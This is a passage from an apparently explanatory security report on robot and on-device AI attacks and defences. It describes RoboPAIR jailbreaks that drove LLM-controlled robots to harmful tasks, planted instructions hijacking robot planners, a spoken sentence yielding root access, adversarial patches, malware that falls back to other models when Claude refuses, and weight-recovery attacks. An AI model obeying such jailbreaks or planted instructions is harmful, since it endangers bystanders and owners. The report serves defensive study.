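### Spreading from robot to robot

Makris and Finisterre warned that UniPwn could spread by itself, with an infected robot finding other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and taking them over. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot, so at that point self-spreading was still a plausible prediction.

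In two later demonstrations, attacks also spread from one robot to another, though through different flaws. At GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, the research group DARKNAVY hijacked a humanoid robot with spoken commands and used it to take over a second robot within minutes, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* notes that the second robot was offline. Laflamme's Bluetooth attack spread from one G1 to another, but he tested it on only two robots in the same room. How far it would spread in a warehouse depends on how often vulnerable robots come within range of each other.

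A printed sign or a spoken request does not normally spread from robot to robot like this, though it can mislead several robots if they all see or hear it.

### RoboPAIR and the robot's language model

Language models trained to refuse harmful requests often comply if someone rewords the request, a technique called jailbreaking. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, automated the search for such wordings with a program called RoboPAIR. It adapts PAIR, an attack on chatbots, by adding a check that the robot could carry out the model's commands.

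The researchers tested three systems on seven harmful tasks each and tried every task five times. The tasks for Dolphins, a driving model from Nvidia, included planning to drive into pedestrians. The tasks for the Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, and the Go2 included blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching people.

| System | Where the language model ran | Direct requests | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
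|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | On a computer, using downloadable weights and recorded video | 5 of 35 | 9 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal | OpenAI's servers (GPT-4o) | 1 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2 | OpenAI's servers (GPT-3.5) | 3 of 35 | 17 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The Dolphins result counts harmful plans, since no car was involved, while the Go2 result counts only movements the robot physically carried out. The Go2's language model did not run on the robot, so protecting the robot's files would not have protected the model. The evidence that it was GPT-3.5 is the model's answer and the date Unitree released the feature, but RoboPAIR also succeeded every time when the researchers prepared the requests with GPT-4.

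The Go2 complied 34 times out of 35 when the researchers asked for the same movements with fewer details of the harmful purpose, so a sophisticated search was hardly necessary. Walking forward a metre and sitting down is harmless unless the robot is carrying a bomb, and the model can't tell whether it is from the movement alone. The robot's refusals also depended on language. Huang, Li and colleagues found that the Go2 rejected inappropriate requests in English but answered equivalent ones in Chinese.

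Robey and colleagues sent commands to their own Go2 through Unitree's phone app. The robot's compliance is a failure of the vendor's safety training, but it becomes a takeover only if someone other than the owner can give the commands. A stranger could do so by speaking to an unattended robot that accepts any voice, or by showing it a sign. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues used misleading signs to hijack models that interpret camera images, including one controlling a real robotic vehicle.

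More recent models still follow planted instructions. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, tried to change the missions of two models that were planning a robot's actions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. The models followed the change in 109 of 240 trials. The trials tested only the plans, without a robot or a simulator.

### Models that turn images into movement

The Go2's language model chose from a list of functions, such as walking or sitting down. A vision-language-action model instead takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and directly calculates a robot arm's next movement, often as seven numbers for its change of position, its rotation and the gripper. A filter may therefore have no sentence or named function to inspect. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that training a model to give safe answers in words does not guarantee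 safe movement.

An attacker can disrupt such a model with a printed picture, calculated by methods like those used on SafetyCore. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) provides the strongest evidence from a real robot, an arm controlled by the publicly available model OpenVLA. With an 18-centimetre square picture in view of the camera above it, the arm's success rate fell from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another, over 50 trials per condition.

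Those pictures made the robot fail, but an attacker may want it to move in a particular way. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) made natural-looking pictures that steered a robot towards a chosen action. A real robot arm froze when one of the pictures came into view, resumed work when the researchers removed it and froze again when they put it back. In another test, a picture made the arm wrongly move forward.

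The researchers' main success rates, 79.3 to 100 per cent, come from simulation and count every failed task as a successful attack, even if the robot did not make the movement the attacker chose. OpenVLA failed 23.5 per cent of the simulated tasks with no picture and 39.5 per cent with an ordinary picture. The second figure is the fairer baseline, and the lowest attack result is about 40 percentage points above it. The researchers could make the attack pictures without seeing the model's weights, but each one took 204,800 queries to the model at their standard setting. An attacker would therefore need their own copy of the robot's model or prolonged access to it.

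An attacker can avoid those queries by practising on a different model. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculated a picture using one model, FastWAM, and tested it in simulation on others. The success rate of one of these, LaWAM, fell from 99 to about 37 per cent. A random picture reduced it only to about 92 per cent, so most of the drop came from the picture's content. The attacker could also choose which object the robot would mishandle by placing the same picture under that object.

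### The two routes compared

| | Bluetooth flaws (UniPwn) | Hostile words or pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Bluetooth range, once | A way to reach the model's microphone, camera or text input, usually each time |
| Traces left | Possibly altered files or passwords, which root access can help to hide | No altered files; perhaps a conversation log, a recording or the picture itself |
| What a vendor's fix does | Closes the flaw, if the robot still accepts updates | Makes attacks less likely to succeed, but new wordings or pictures may work |
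| After a restart | Can continue if the intruder changed the start-up files | Stops unless the input returns or the model saved it |
| Possible physical harm | Anything the hardware allows, possibly with safety checks disabled | Anything the model is able to order |

The difference matters most to the owner after an attack. The arm returns to normal once the hostile picture is removed. A robot that an intruder has controlled with root access may need its software completely reinstalled from a trusted copy, which an owner could not verify on the Go2.

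An attacker can also combine the routes. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, presented at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference, Qu, Xu and Xiao showed that a single spoken or written sentence to a Unitree humanoid's AI agent could lead to root access. They could then watch the camera's live video and control the speaker. Retraining the model might block that sentence, but preventing the agent from running any system commands with root access is more reliable.

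Laflamme warned that an intruder with root access could also replace the G1's on-board image recognition models or plant backdoors in them. Fixing the Bluetooth flaw afterwards would leave an altered model in place unless the owner also checked or replaced it.

### Limits enforced by a separate controller

A separate controller can sit between the motors and the computer that runs the model. It can cap speed and force and keep the robot inside a permitted area, whatever commands the model sends. Huang, Li and colleagues recommend isolating safety-critical controls from the software that users interact with.

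The Go2's obstacle avoidance was not isolated in this way. Robey and colleagues found that the robot's language model could turn it off, after which the robot walked into obstacles. The Jackal's language model could not access the low-level controls, but RoboPAIR still succeeded in all 35 attempts because the functions the model could use were enough for the harmful tasks.

A second computer does not guarantee isolation either. Laflamme's Bluetooth attack gained root access to the G1's Locomotion PC, which controls movement, and he warned that an intruder could disable collision detection. Qu and colleagues changed the software of the G1 AIR, a consumer model, to unlock movements that Unitree had disabled. The controller would need its own protected firmware to withstand root access elsewhere on the robot, and neither the main computer nor a wireless connection should be able to relax the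 limits. It would also need its own sensors for some limits, because an intruder could falsify the robot's reported position.

Speed limits are effective against collisions because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

The G1 weighs about 41 kilograms. At 2 metres a second it has about 82 joules of kinetic energy, but at half a metre a second it has only about 5. Stopping a humanoid is more complicated than slowing it down, because it could collapse when the power is cut. If its centre of mass dropped by half a metre, the fall would release about 200 joules. The controller therefore has to bring the robot to a stable position, not just switch off the motors.

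The seven tasks that Robey and colleagues gave the Jackal and the Go2 illustrate how much such limits could prevent.

| Task | Would limits on speed, force and area help? |
|---|---|
| Collide with a person | Yes, by reducing the impact |
| Push shelves onto a person | Yes, if the force limit is low enough |
| Enter a forbidden zone | Yes, if the controller knows the boundary |
| Block an emergency exit | Only if the area in front of the exit is off limits |
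| Deliver a bomb | No, unless the target is outside the permitted area |
| Search for weapons | No |
| Secretly watch people | No |

A controller that treats standing still as safe also can't protect against an attack meant to freeze the robot, like the one Han and colleagues used on a robot arm.

A robot can record people covertly without moving. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1 sends sound, video and laser scans over its local network without encryption, so anyone on that network could record them. The robot also sent reports to remote servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. The captured reports contained data such as battery levels and joint temperatures and, at about 4.5 kilobytes each, were too small for video. The researchers could not confirm that the robot sent sound or pictures to those servers, but they measured about a megabit a second on one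 of the connections, far more traffic than the reports would produce. A lens cover or a switch that disconnects the microphone would stop recording more reliably than a limit on movement, though a robot can't navigate by a covered camera.

A speed limit also doesn't prevent a robot from delivering something to the wrong place. Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a hospital robot that reads a false notice and takes medicine to the wrong nurses' station. The robot could do this while travelling slowly, avoiding every obstacle and staying in the permitted corridor. To stop it, a check outside the model would have to compare the destination with the one the hospital had authorised.

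## Chrome's built-in model as an intruder's tool

An intruder who already controls a person's computer account can give the computer's AI model work just as the owner would, without having to deceive it. Google's browser, Chrome, installs a general-purpose language model called Gemini Nano on many desktops and laptops. In *Living off the Local Model* (2026), Fleshman of the US Army Cyber Institute and Lucas of the chipmaker Nvidia measured how well Gemini Nano could help an intruder find passwords and private documents.

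### A model that needs no account

Intruders often use the tools they find on a computer, such as its built-in scripting programs, instead of bringing their own. Security researchers call this living off the land. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) extended the idea to language models. In it, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues wrote a script that looked for a model the owner had set up and had that model write the harmful code. An intruder using this method depends on whatever model is there, and most people have never set one up. Chrome makes the method more practical because it puts much the same model on a very large number of computers.

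Malware that relies on a cloud model is easier to interrupt. Help Net Security's *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* (2026) describes VOLTA-AUTODOXER, a Windows program that steals passwords, payment cards and logins, then asks a cloud model to rank the victim's valuables by how easily someone could turn them into money. The request goes first to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and, if Claude refuses, to models from two other companies. The malware sends these requests through an intermediary service, which can cancel the account key the malware needs. The requests also cross the network, where a company's security team can notice or block them.

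Gemini Nano needs no account and runs offline once Chrome has downloaded it. Fleshman and Lucas saw no network traffic while it ran. An intruder still has to get the stolen data out, but one private key is much smaller than a folder of documents.

As with SafetyCore, firmware-style checks would find nothing wrong, because the browser and the model are genuine Google files.

The model might refuse to help an intruder. Oesch and colleagues argue that companies should treat a model's safety training as a security feature and "uncensored" models, which have had that training removed, as a risk. Refusals are probably a better defence against requests to write malware than against requests to sort files. An intruder looking for passwords would ask the model which files contain them, but so would a security team cleaning up stray passwords, and the model can't distinguish the two requests.

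### Finding the files that matter

The main test used 500 code files from a public collection. Half contained a real credential, such as a password or a private key, and the rest contained decoys, such as placeholder passwords. The model had to identify which files held a real credential, but did not have to copy it out.

Two numbers describe the result. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged files that really contain a credential. Recall, $R$, is the share of files with credentials that the model flagged. The F1 score combines them:

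$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't get a high score by doing well on only one. In a second test, Fleshman and Lucas replaced the decoys with ordinary library files. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the calculated score of a program that flags every file when half of them contain credentials.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
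|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano, among decoys | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Gemini Nano, among ordinary files | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Flagging every file | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Among decoys, the model does not score much better than it would by flagging every file. Fleshman and Lucas consider the second test closer to real life because most computers hold far more ordinary files than decoys. They are right, but ordinary files also far outnumber files with credentials, which lowers the precision.

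If the second test was also evenly split, the model wrongly flagged about one in ten ordinary files. On a computer with 10,000 files, 20 of them with credentials, it would find about 19 of the 20 and flag roughly 1,000 others. The intruder would have a tenth as many files to read, but that is still a lot. Scanning all 10,000 files would take about four hours at the laptop's speed of 1.4 seconds per prompt, or ten hours without the graphics chip.

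The paper does not compare the model with an ordinary program that searches for typical password patterns, so it is unclear how much the model adds for this kind of file. A language model should have a bigger advantage with emails and pictures, which follow no fixed pattern. On emails from Enron, the collapsed US energy company, Gemini Nano scored an F1 of 0.92 for detecting any personal data and 0.74 for contact details, financial data and government identifiers. Another AI model supplied the correct answers, so these scores measure agreement with that model rather than a person. Gemini Nano also sorted 250 photographs into ten easily distinguished categories with 98 per cent accuracy.

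### From single answers to a whole job

The model needs a separate program to act on a computer. Fleshman and Lucas wrote a small one that gives the model a list of tools, such as one for reading a file. The model replies with the name of a tool and its inputs, and the program runs the tool and returns the result.

A separate test measured how well Gemini Nano calls tools, using 840 items from a standard benchmark, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. The model made the right call in 90 per cent of the 400 items that offered one tool, and in 92 per cent of the 200 that offered several. In the other 240 items, no tool suited the request. The model correctly made no call in 75 per cent of these and made up a plausible one in the other 25 per cent. Overall, it was right 86 per cent of the time.

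The researchers then staged a complete operation. The model had to read a password from a sticky note in a webcam picture and use it to open an encrypted archive of five files. It then had to find the one containing a private key of the kind that gives access to other computers, and copy that file into a folder. The webcam picture was artificial, and the test ended before any data left the laptop.

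When the researchers gave the model only the open goal of recovering any credentials, it succeeded in 60 per cent of trials. It could carry out each step but often repeated pointless actions or failed to recognise that it had found what it needed. When they added a written four-step plan and a checklist that the program kept up to date, it succeeded in 41 of 50 trials. In seven of the nine failures, it misread the password at first and ran out of steps. In the other two, it found the key but copied a to-do list instead of the key.

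Fleshman and Lucas conclude that the model is a poor planner but reliably executes someone else's plan. "Reliably" overstates a success rate of 82 per cent, and with only 50 trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 69 to 90 per cent. The plan also included the location of the archive's password, which was on a note on the desk. An intruder who knew that could do the job by hand in a few minutes. Because Fleshman and Lucas introduced the plan and the checklist together, the trials don't show which of them helped.

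All the tests ran on one laptop with a fairly good graphics chip, and they included only one staged scenario. The sorting results are probably a better guide to the near future than the staged operation. An intruder could use the same general instruction, to look through the documents and list the promising ones, on every computer they got into.

### Is it Chrome's job to stop this?

Before Chrome downloads the model for a web page, it checks that a person has interacted with the page. Fleshman and Lucas found two ways around the check and reported them to Google in November 2026. Google marked the report "Won't Fix".

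The *Chrome Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, explains that malicious code running under the user's account "can do anything you can do". It can read the user's files, email them to someone and alter Chrome itself, so no protection inside Chrome could offer a serious guarantee. Chromium therefore excludes such attackers from its threat model, the list of dangers that the browser is meant to withstand. Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* explains that local attacks on its Edge browser don't qualify for a reward either.

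Fleshman and Lucas argue that the model makes an intruder's work cheaper, not that it gives access to anything new. Someone who has broken into a thousand computers can't read everything on them, and a free assistant on each one makes it cheaper to sort through the contents. Ryan Fetterman of Cisco Talos, the security team that found the VOLTA-AUTODOXER malware, makes a similar point in The Indian Express' *What is Volta-Autodoxer, new AI-enhanced malware profiling victims for hackers in seconds?* He argues that intruders who identify valuable targets sooner probably have a better chance of using the stolen logins. It is unclear whether anyone has used the malware yet.

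Google is right that an intruder could still open every file if the company removed Gemini Nano. But that doesn't address how much effort the model saves the intruder, which the study only partly settles. The intruder could instead copy the files and sort them elsewhere with a much stronger model, or download a small model onto the computer. Both require transferring a lot of data, so the built-in model is most useful on a computer where someone would notice the transfer.

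Google wants Gemini Nano to get better at reading and summarising, which would also make it more useful to an intruder.

### Removing the model, or seeing it run

Chrome downloads the model by default, so owners had little say in whether they got it. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) quotes a statement in which Google said it had offered the model since 2024 and began adding an off switch to Chrome's settings in February 2026. In May, the reporter still could not find the switch on a Mac. According to Android Authority, turning off "On-device AI" deletes the model file and stops further downloads. Features that depend on the model then stop working. Google lists scam detection among the model's uses, so an owner who removes it may lose some protection against fraud.

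Organisations can remove the model from all their computers with a policy, a setting that an administrator applies centrally. Fleshman and Lucas found two Chrome policies that fully prevent its use. One makes the built-in AI functions unavailable to web pages, and the other deletes the model and blocks new downloads. Neither is on by default. Microsoft offers the second policy for Edge too. By May 2025, the US Defense Information Systems Agency's security guide for Chrome on Windows required administrators to disable the local model (STIG Viewer, *GenAI local foundational model must be disabled*, 2025).

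The Chromium project warns that such policies are not by default a security boundary against the person using the computer, except on ChromeOS, Google's own operating system. On Windows, following the American guide stores the setting in a part of the system that an ordinary account normally can't change. The setting should therefore be harder to undo for the intruder in this study, but not for an intruder with administrator rights.

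Fleshman and Lucas also recommend an inventory of installed models, so that an organisation decides about each one instead of accepting the default. A single check isn't enough, because Chrome can add or remove its model later. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome usually downloads Gemini Nano when a website or extension first needs it, and deletes it when the disk is nearly full.

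For owners who keep the model, Fleshman and Lucas want browsers to show when it is running, just as they show when the camera or microphone is in use. They also want Chrome to report to administrators which sites use the model and how often. *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, by the security vendor TrendAI, states that any secure website can run the installed model with no consent prompt, usage indicator or rate limit. A visible indicator would help owners notice when a website does this, but it would be less dependable against an intruder who can alter Chrome, unless the operating system displayed it.

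Another proposal is to make the model work only in the Chrome profile that downloaded it. A profile is a separate set of browser settings and data, and a copy of the model can currently work in a different one. The change would prevent that, but an intruder could still use the model in the owner's own profile.

Oesch and colleagues suggest a narrower control that lets people switch off code generation if they don't need it. Summaries and proofreading would still be available to the owner, but also to an intruder, who could use the summaries to sort files.

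### Phones, hubs and cameras

Fleshman and Lucas expect the same problem on any general-purpose computer that comes with a local model. Microsoft, for example, makes one available to apps on some Windows computers. How far the problem extends to other devices depends on what the model can do, which programs may call it and what data those programs can reach.

Many recent Android phones also have a built-in model, but with stricter limits on its use. Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano is only for desktops and laptops, while these phones have a shared copy that apps can use. According to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, only the app in the foreground may run the model, and each app has a quota. A malicious app therefore couldn't use it to work through thousands of files in the background. Android also keeps apps out of each other's private files. An intruder with root access might get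 past these limits, but the intruder in the Chrome study needed only an ordinary account.

Most cameras could not run Gemini Nano. Chrome's requirements for it include 22 gigabytes of free storage and either a graphics chip with more than 4 gigabytes of memory or 16 gigabytes of main memory and four processor cores (Google, 2024). A camera's own model is also much less versatile than Gemini Nano. An intruder with root access to a Wyze camera could perhaps use its detector to find the hours when nobody is home in its recordings, but not to look for passwords.

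A home hub that runs a general language model would be closer to the Chrome case, especially if it also stores calendars and recordings. Android's foreground rule wouldn't suit it, because a hub does much of its work when nobody is at the screen. Its maker would need another limit, such as a list of programs allowed to call the model, which the owner could read and shorten.

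## AI accelerators, and enclaves that isolate the model

A list of programs allowed to call a model works only if the operating system can enforce it, and an AI accelerator can let a program bypass the operating system. In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) examined accelerators from seven vendors (Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip). On six of the seven, an ordinary app could use the accelerator to do things the operating system would not have let the app do directly. The problem affects more than 128 main-chip designs and more than 100 million devices.

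Vendors can tighten the checks on the accelerator. They can also move the model into an enclave, where a compromised operating system can't read it. However, most enclave designs protect the vendor's weights better than they protect the owner.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem. A program or chip with wide powers uses them for someone who has no right to them, because nothing checks who made the request. Suppose a hotel guest asks a cleaner to fetch a bag from room 12, which the guest's own key doesn't open. The cleaner has a master key and doesn't ask whose room it is, so the guest gets a stranger's bag.

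A phone's accelerator may be able to access memory that the app using it cannot. To classify a picture, an app gives the accelerator the picture's memory address and an address for the result. A malicious app could instead give the address where a banking app keeps a password, and have the accelerator copy the password to memory that the malicious app can read. It might also have the accelerator overwrite another program's data. If it could overwrite the right part of the operating system, it could gain root access.

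The main processor blocks such requests when they come directly from an app. The operating system keeps a page table for each running program, listing the memory the program may use, and the processor checks every access against it. In *Speed Kills*, a talk with the same title as the paper, Danduri explains that the accelerator has one set of page tables for all programs and no record of which program sent each command.

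Vendors accepted this for speed. The app, the operating system and the accelerator share memory, so pictures and commands can reach the accelerator with little involvement from the operating system. Danduri warns that programs could reach each other's data even if the vendor protected the operating system's own memory.

An intruder could use this access to take over a model. A malicious app might change the weights of another app's detector in memory, or the answer the detector has just produced, and a hash check of the stored model file would still pass. This would be more reliable than Rowhammer, because a command to the accelerator specifies the exact address.

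The intruder first needs a program on the device, either a malicious app or a legitimate one they have compromised. Getting one is easier on a phone, where owners install many apps, than on a camera that runs only the manufacturer's software.

### Repairing the driver or the chip

The vendors acknowledged the findings, which are listed as CVE-2025-66425. One of the two kinds of fix Danduri proposes is to have the driver, the part of the operating system that operates the hardware, inspect every command before the accelerator receives it. That may require vendors to open up the closed-source code that builds the commands. To work out how each accelerator handles memory, Danduri and Machiry needed DeputyHunt, a tool that combines a language model with program analysis.

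The other fix is to change the accelerator's firmware so that, before reading or writing memory, it has the main processor confirm that the command may use that address. Danduri and Machiry tested a defence that checks addresses on demand and measured an overhead of about 15 per cent in a simulator. They call this minimal, but it would slow a camera whose accelerator could only just analyse 30 frames a second to about 26.

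Developers have fixed related flaws in drivers. *Security Lessons from Auditing the Linux accel/ethosu Driver* (Bilal, 2026) describes an audit that led to seven fixes in one Linux accelerator driver, some for memory requests that the driver had not checked properly. Linux developers also added the fixes to older supported versions where appropriate. Intel (2025) released updates to fix flaws in accelerator drivers that could leak information or stop the system working. A camera owner benefits from a Linux fix only when the manufacturer includes it in new firmware.

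Many computers also have an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory an attached chip can reach. The Hacker News (2026) describes GPUBreach, an attack on Nvidia graphics chips that works even with the IOMMU switched on. It uses Rowhammer to corrupt the graphics chip's page tables. The chip then writes false data into memory that the IOMMU lets it reach because that memory belongs to the chip's own driver. The attacker gains root access by exploiting programming errors in the driver. The researchers also used GPUBreach to make models less accurate.

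### TZ-LLM, a language model inside an enclave

An enclave is designed on the assumption that an intruder will take over the main operating system. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a whole language model in an enclave based on TrustZone, Arm's isolation hardware for phone chips. TrustZone divides a device into an ordinary side, which runs the main operating system and the apps, and a secure side with its own small operating system. They used the enclave to stop a curious user or a malicious app from copying the model's decrypted weights from memory.

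Language models are large compared with the programs that enclaves usually run. The weights of Llama-3-8B, one of the test models, take up 8 gigabytes even at 8 bits each, and phones have at most 24 gigabytes of memory. Permanently reserving 8 gigabytes for the model would leave too little for apps. In a simple version of the enclave, loading the model for each request added 11.6 seconds. Clearing a continuous block of memory took up to 4.2 seconds of this, starting the inference engine took 2.3, decryption took 0.9, and reading the file from storage took most of the rest. The simple enclave also couldn't use the accelerator, so the main processor had to read the prompt, which took 164 seconds for 512 tokens.

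TZ-LLM handles a request in these steps:

1. The weights are in ordinary storage, encrypted. The key to them is encrypted too, and only the enclave's operating system can decrypt it. It releases the key only to the program that runs the model.
2. When an app sends a prompt, the enclave asks the main operating system for memory directly next to the memory it already has. TrustZone can protect only eight unbroken regions, so the enclave checks that the new block fits.
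3. The main operating system loads encrypted weights into the block. The enclave then locks the block against the ordinary side and decrypts the weights there.
4. The model starts calculating with its first layers while later ones are still loading. This works because a language model normally uses its layers in a fixed order.
5. After the answer, the enclave wipes the memory and returns it, starting with the last layers. If there is room, it keeps the first layers so that the next answer can begin sooner.

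The accelerator needs a separate arrangement because ordinary apps also use it, for jobs such as retouching photos. Its normal driver has about 60,000 lines of code, and moving all of it into the enclave would bring its flaws in too. Wang and colleagues therefore left that driver outside the enclave, where it manages the job queue and the power supply. They wrote a second driver of about 1,000 lines that sits inside the enclave and only runs the model's jobs.

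When the model's turn comes, the small driver blocks the ordinary side from the accelerator's controls. It waits for any running job to finish, then gives the accelerator access to the protected memory. If it gave access sooner, an app's unfinished job could read the weights. The small driver also numbers the model's jobs, so a compromised operating system can't repeat them or change their order.

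This protects the model from the confused deputy problem. While the accelerator is working for an ordinary app, the hardware blocks it from accessing the enclave's memory, whatever address the app supplies. Apps outside the enclave aren't protected, so a malicious app could still use a vulnerable accelerator to read the banking app's password.

### What TZ-LLM costs in speed

Wang and colleagues tested several models on an Orange Pi, a small development board with a Rockchip processor and accelerator. The table gives the range of averages across models and tasks.

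| TZ-LLM compared with | Delay before the first token | Speed of generation after that |
|---|---|---|
| The model without an enclave | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| The simple enclave | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |

An answer that starts after 2 seconds without the enclave would start after 2.1 to 2.6 seconds with it, which most owners would probably accept. But the version without an enclave also loaded its weights on demand, using the same overlapping steps. A phone that always keeps its model in memory would answer sooner than either, so an owner switching from one could notice a larger increase in delay than the table shows.

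TZ-LLM is also less efficient for models that use only some of their weights for each answer. It loads all the weights in advance because it can't predict which ones the model will need.

### AISeal, a vault for personal data

Google's AISeal is mainly meant to protect the owner's data. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) explains that a phone assistant may need an index linking the owner's emails, messages and appointments. Anyone who stole the index would have most of the owner's private life in one place. AISeal is designed to keep the index secret even if an intruder takes over Android completely.

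It does this with a protected virtual machine, which works like a second computer inside the phone, with its own memory. A hypervisor called pKVM, a small program that runs beneath Android, stops Android from reading that memory. In Google's plan, an assistant will look up the calendar and have a model summarise it inside the virtual machine, and only the summary will pass to Android. pKVM has a SESIP Level 5 security certificate, a level that, according to Google, no other software security system for mass-market electronics had reached. The certificate covers only the hypervisor, not how an assistant running above it will respond to a hostile email.

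Google has not yet delivered much of the plan. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) listed AISeal as part of Android 17 in May. In October Google began rolling out the protected storage, without naming the phones that have it, according to Sada El-Balad's *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك.. سلاح جوجل الجديد لحماية رسائلك وبياناتك من الاختراق*. Google has set no date for running models and assistants inside that storage, so for now the data an assistant works on presumably has to leave it first. MediaTek's Dimensity 9600 Pro chip supports AISeal and Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips will too, but a phone with a suitable chip doesn't necessarily have an assistant that uses AISeal.

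| | TZ-LLM | AISeal |
|---|---|---|
| Main thing protected | The vendor's weights | The owner's personal data |
| Method of isolation | TrustZone memory regions | Protected virtual machine |
| Contents | The whole model and its inference engine | A database now; models and assistants later |
| Use of the accelerator | Shared with ordinary apps, one job at a time | Direct access in development |
| Stage reached | Prototype on a development board | Storage rolling out on some Android phones |

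Wang and colleagues considered isolating memory with an additional set of page tables, as a hypervisor does, but decided against it. The method can protect scattered pieces of memory, so the phone doesn't have to clear an unbroken stretch. But on their board it slowed ordinary apps by 2.0 per cent on average, and by up to 9.8 per cent, for as long as the protection was on. The additional tables also don't restrict attached chips, so something else has to control what the accelerator may read. Google will have to set those limits correctly when it connects the accelerator to AISeal, because the accelerator will then have access to the owner's messages.

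### Protecting only part of a model

Before TZ-LLM, most enclaves for models had no accelerator. Some developers put the whole model in the enclave and accepted slow calculation. Others put only a small part of the model there and ran the rest on an accelerator outside. TensorShield, a design from 2025, protects only the parts that would help a thief most. In its developers' tests, it ran on average 5.85 times as fast as the best earlier design, and up to 25 times as fast, with nearly the same protection against theft as an enclave around the whole model.

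The weights outside the enclave are open to copying, so many designs disguise them. Encryption won't do, because the accelerator has to calculate with the numbers. A simple disguise shuffles the rows of a layer's weights and multiplies each row $w$ by a secret number $c$. For an input $x$, the accelerator calculates

$$(c\,w)\cdot x = c\,(w\cdot x)$$

and the enclave divides the result by $c$ and puts the rows back in order.

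An attack called ArrowMatch, also from 2025, undoes such disguises by exploiting the fact that multiplying a row by a positive number changes its length but not its direction. Vendors often make a private model by training a public one a little further, so each private row still points in nearly the same direction as the public row it came from. The attacker can measure how closely two rows $u$ and $v$ agree in direction with their cosine similarity:

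$$\cos\theta = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the directions are identical. Suppose the private row is (3, 4), the disguise multiplies it by 5 to give (15, 20), and the matching row of the public model is (3.1, 3.9). The similarity between the disguised row and the public one is 0.9996. The similarity between the disguised row and an unrelated row, such as (4, −3), is 0. Real rows have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a close match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

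Once the attacker has found the match, they can estimate the secret number by comparing the lengths of the two rows. Here the estimate is 5.02, and dividing (15, 20) by it gives about (2.99, 3.99), almost the private row. DynaMO, the tool for disguising phone models described earlier, also multiplies weights by random numbers, so it may have the same weakness wherever a public version of the model exists.

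Wang and colleagues cite the threat from public models as a reason to keep all the weights inside the enclave. They describe one alternative, TEESlice, which trains the model so that the weights outside the enclave reveal nothing private, but the vendor has to change its model to use it. Many of the other methods for disguising weights outside the enclave don't work with quantised weights, which phones need to save memory.

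Partial protection leaves the owner exposed to tampering. An intruder with root access who can't make sense of the disguised weights can still damage them or change the results that the accelerator sends back. Unless the enclave checks those results, it will finish the calculation with false numbers. The StrongBox design has the same weakness. It brings the graphics chip under the enclave's protection but leaves the inference engine outside, where nothing guarantees that it is unaltered.

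### What an enclave does for the owner

An intruder with root access to a phone running TZ-LLM could not copy the weights or read the model's working memory. They could still control what the owner sees, because the app that sends the prompt and receives the answer runs outside the enclave. The intruder could read both, change the prompt or replace the answer, much as the Wyze researchers' relay could have changed the detector's replies. They could also stop the model from working. Wang and colleagues leave that out of their analysis because it doesn't expose the weights, but a camera owner may care far more about keeping the detector running than about keeping its weights secret.

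To prevent this, the enclave would need its own connection to the camera or microphone and its own way to raise the alarm. TrustZone can reserve a device such as a camera for the secure side, but ordinary apps then can't use it. SecDeep, an earlier system, reserved accelerators in this way, so the rest of the phone couldn't use them. On a phone, the secure side and ordinary apps might be able to take turns using the camera, as they do with the accelerator in TZ-LLM. A permanent reservation might work for a security camera, which does little besides detection and recording.

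An enclave can also protect the owner against altered weights and settings. Encryption hides a file but doesn't reliably show that someone has changed it, so the enclave would have to check a signature or hash before loading the model. If the Wyze camera had kept its thresholds, its labels and the program that applied them in such an enclave, root access would not have been enough to relabel people as packages. The check would still miss a backdoor that the supplier planted before signing the model. TZ-LLM also relies on the accelerator hardware being trustworthy, so a malicious chip could change its results.

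Hostile input still reaches a model inside an enclave, so the altered pictures that SafetyCore misclassified would be misclassified there too. An enclave can protect the owner indirectly if it keeps attackers from copying the weights, because adversarial examples succeed far less often when the attacker doesn't have the weights. This benefit disappears if the vendor has published the weights or an attacker copies them from an unprotected device.

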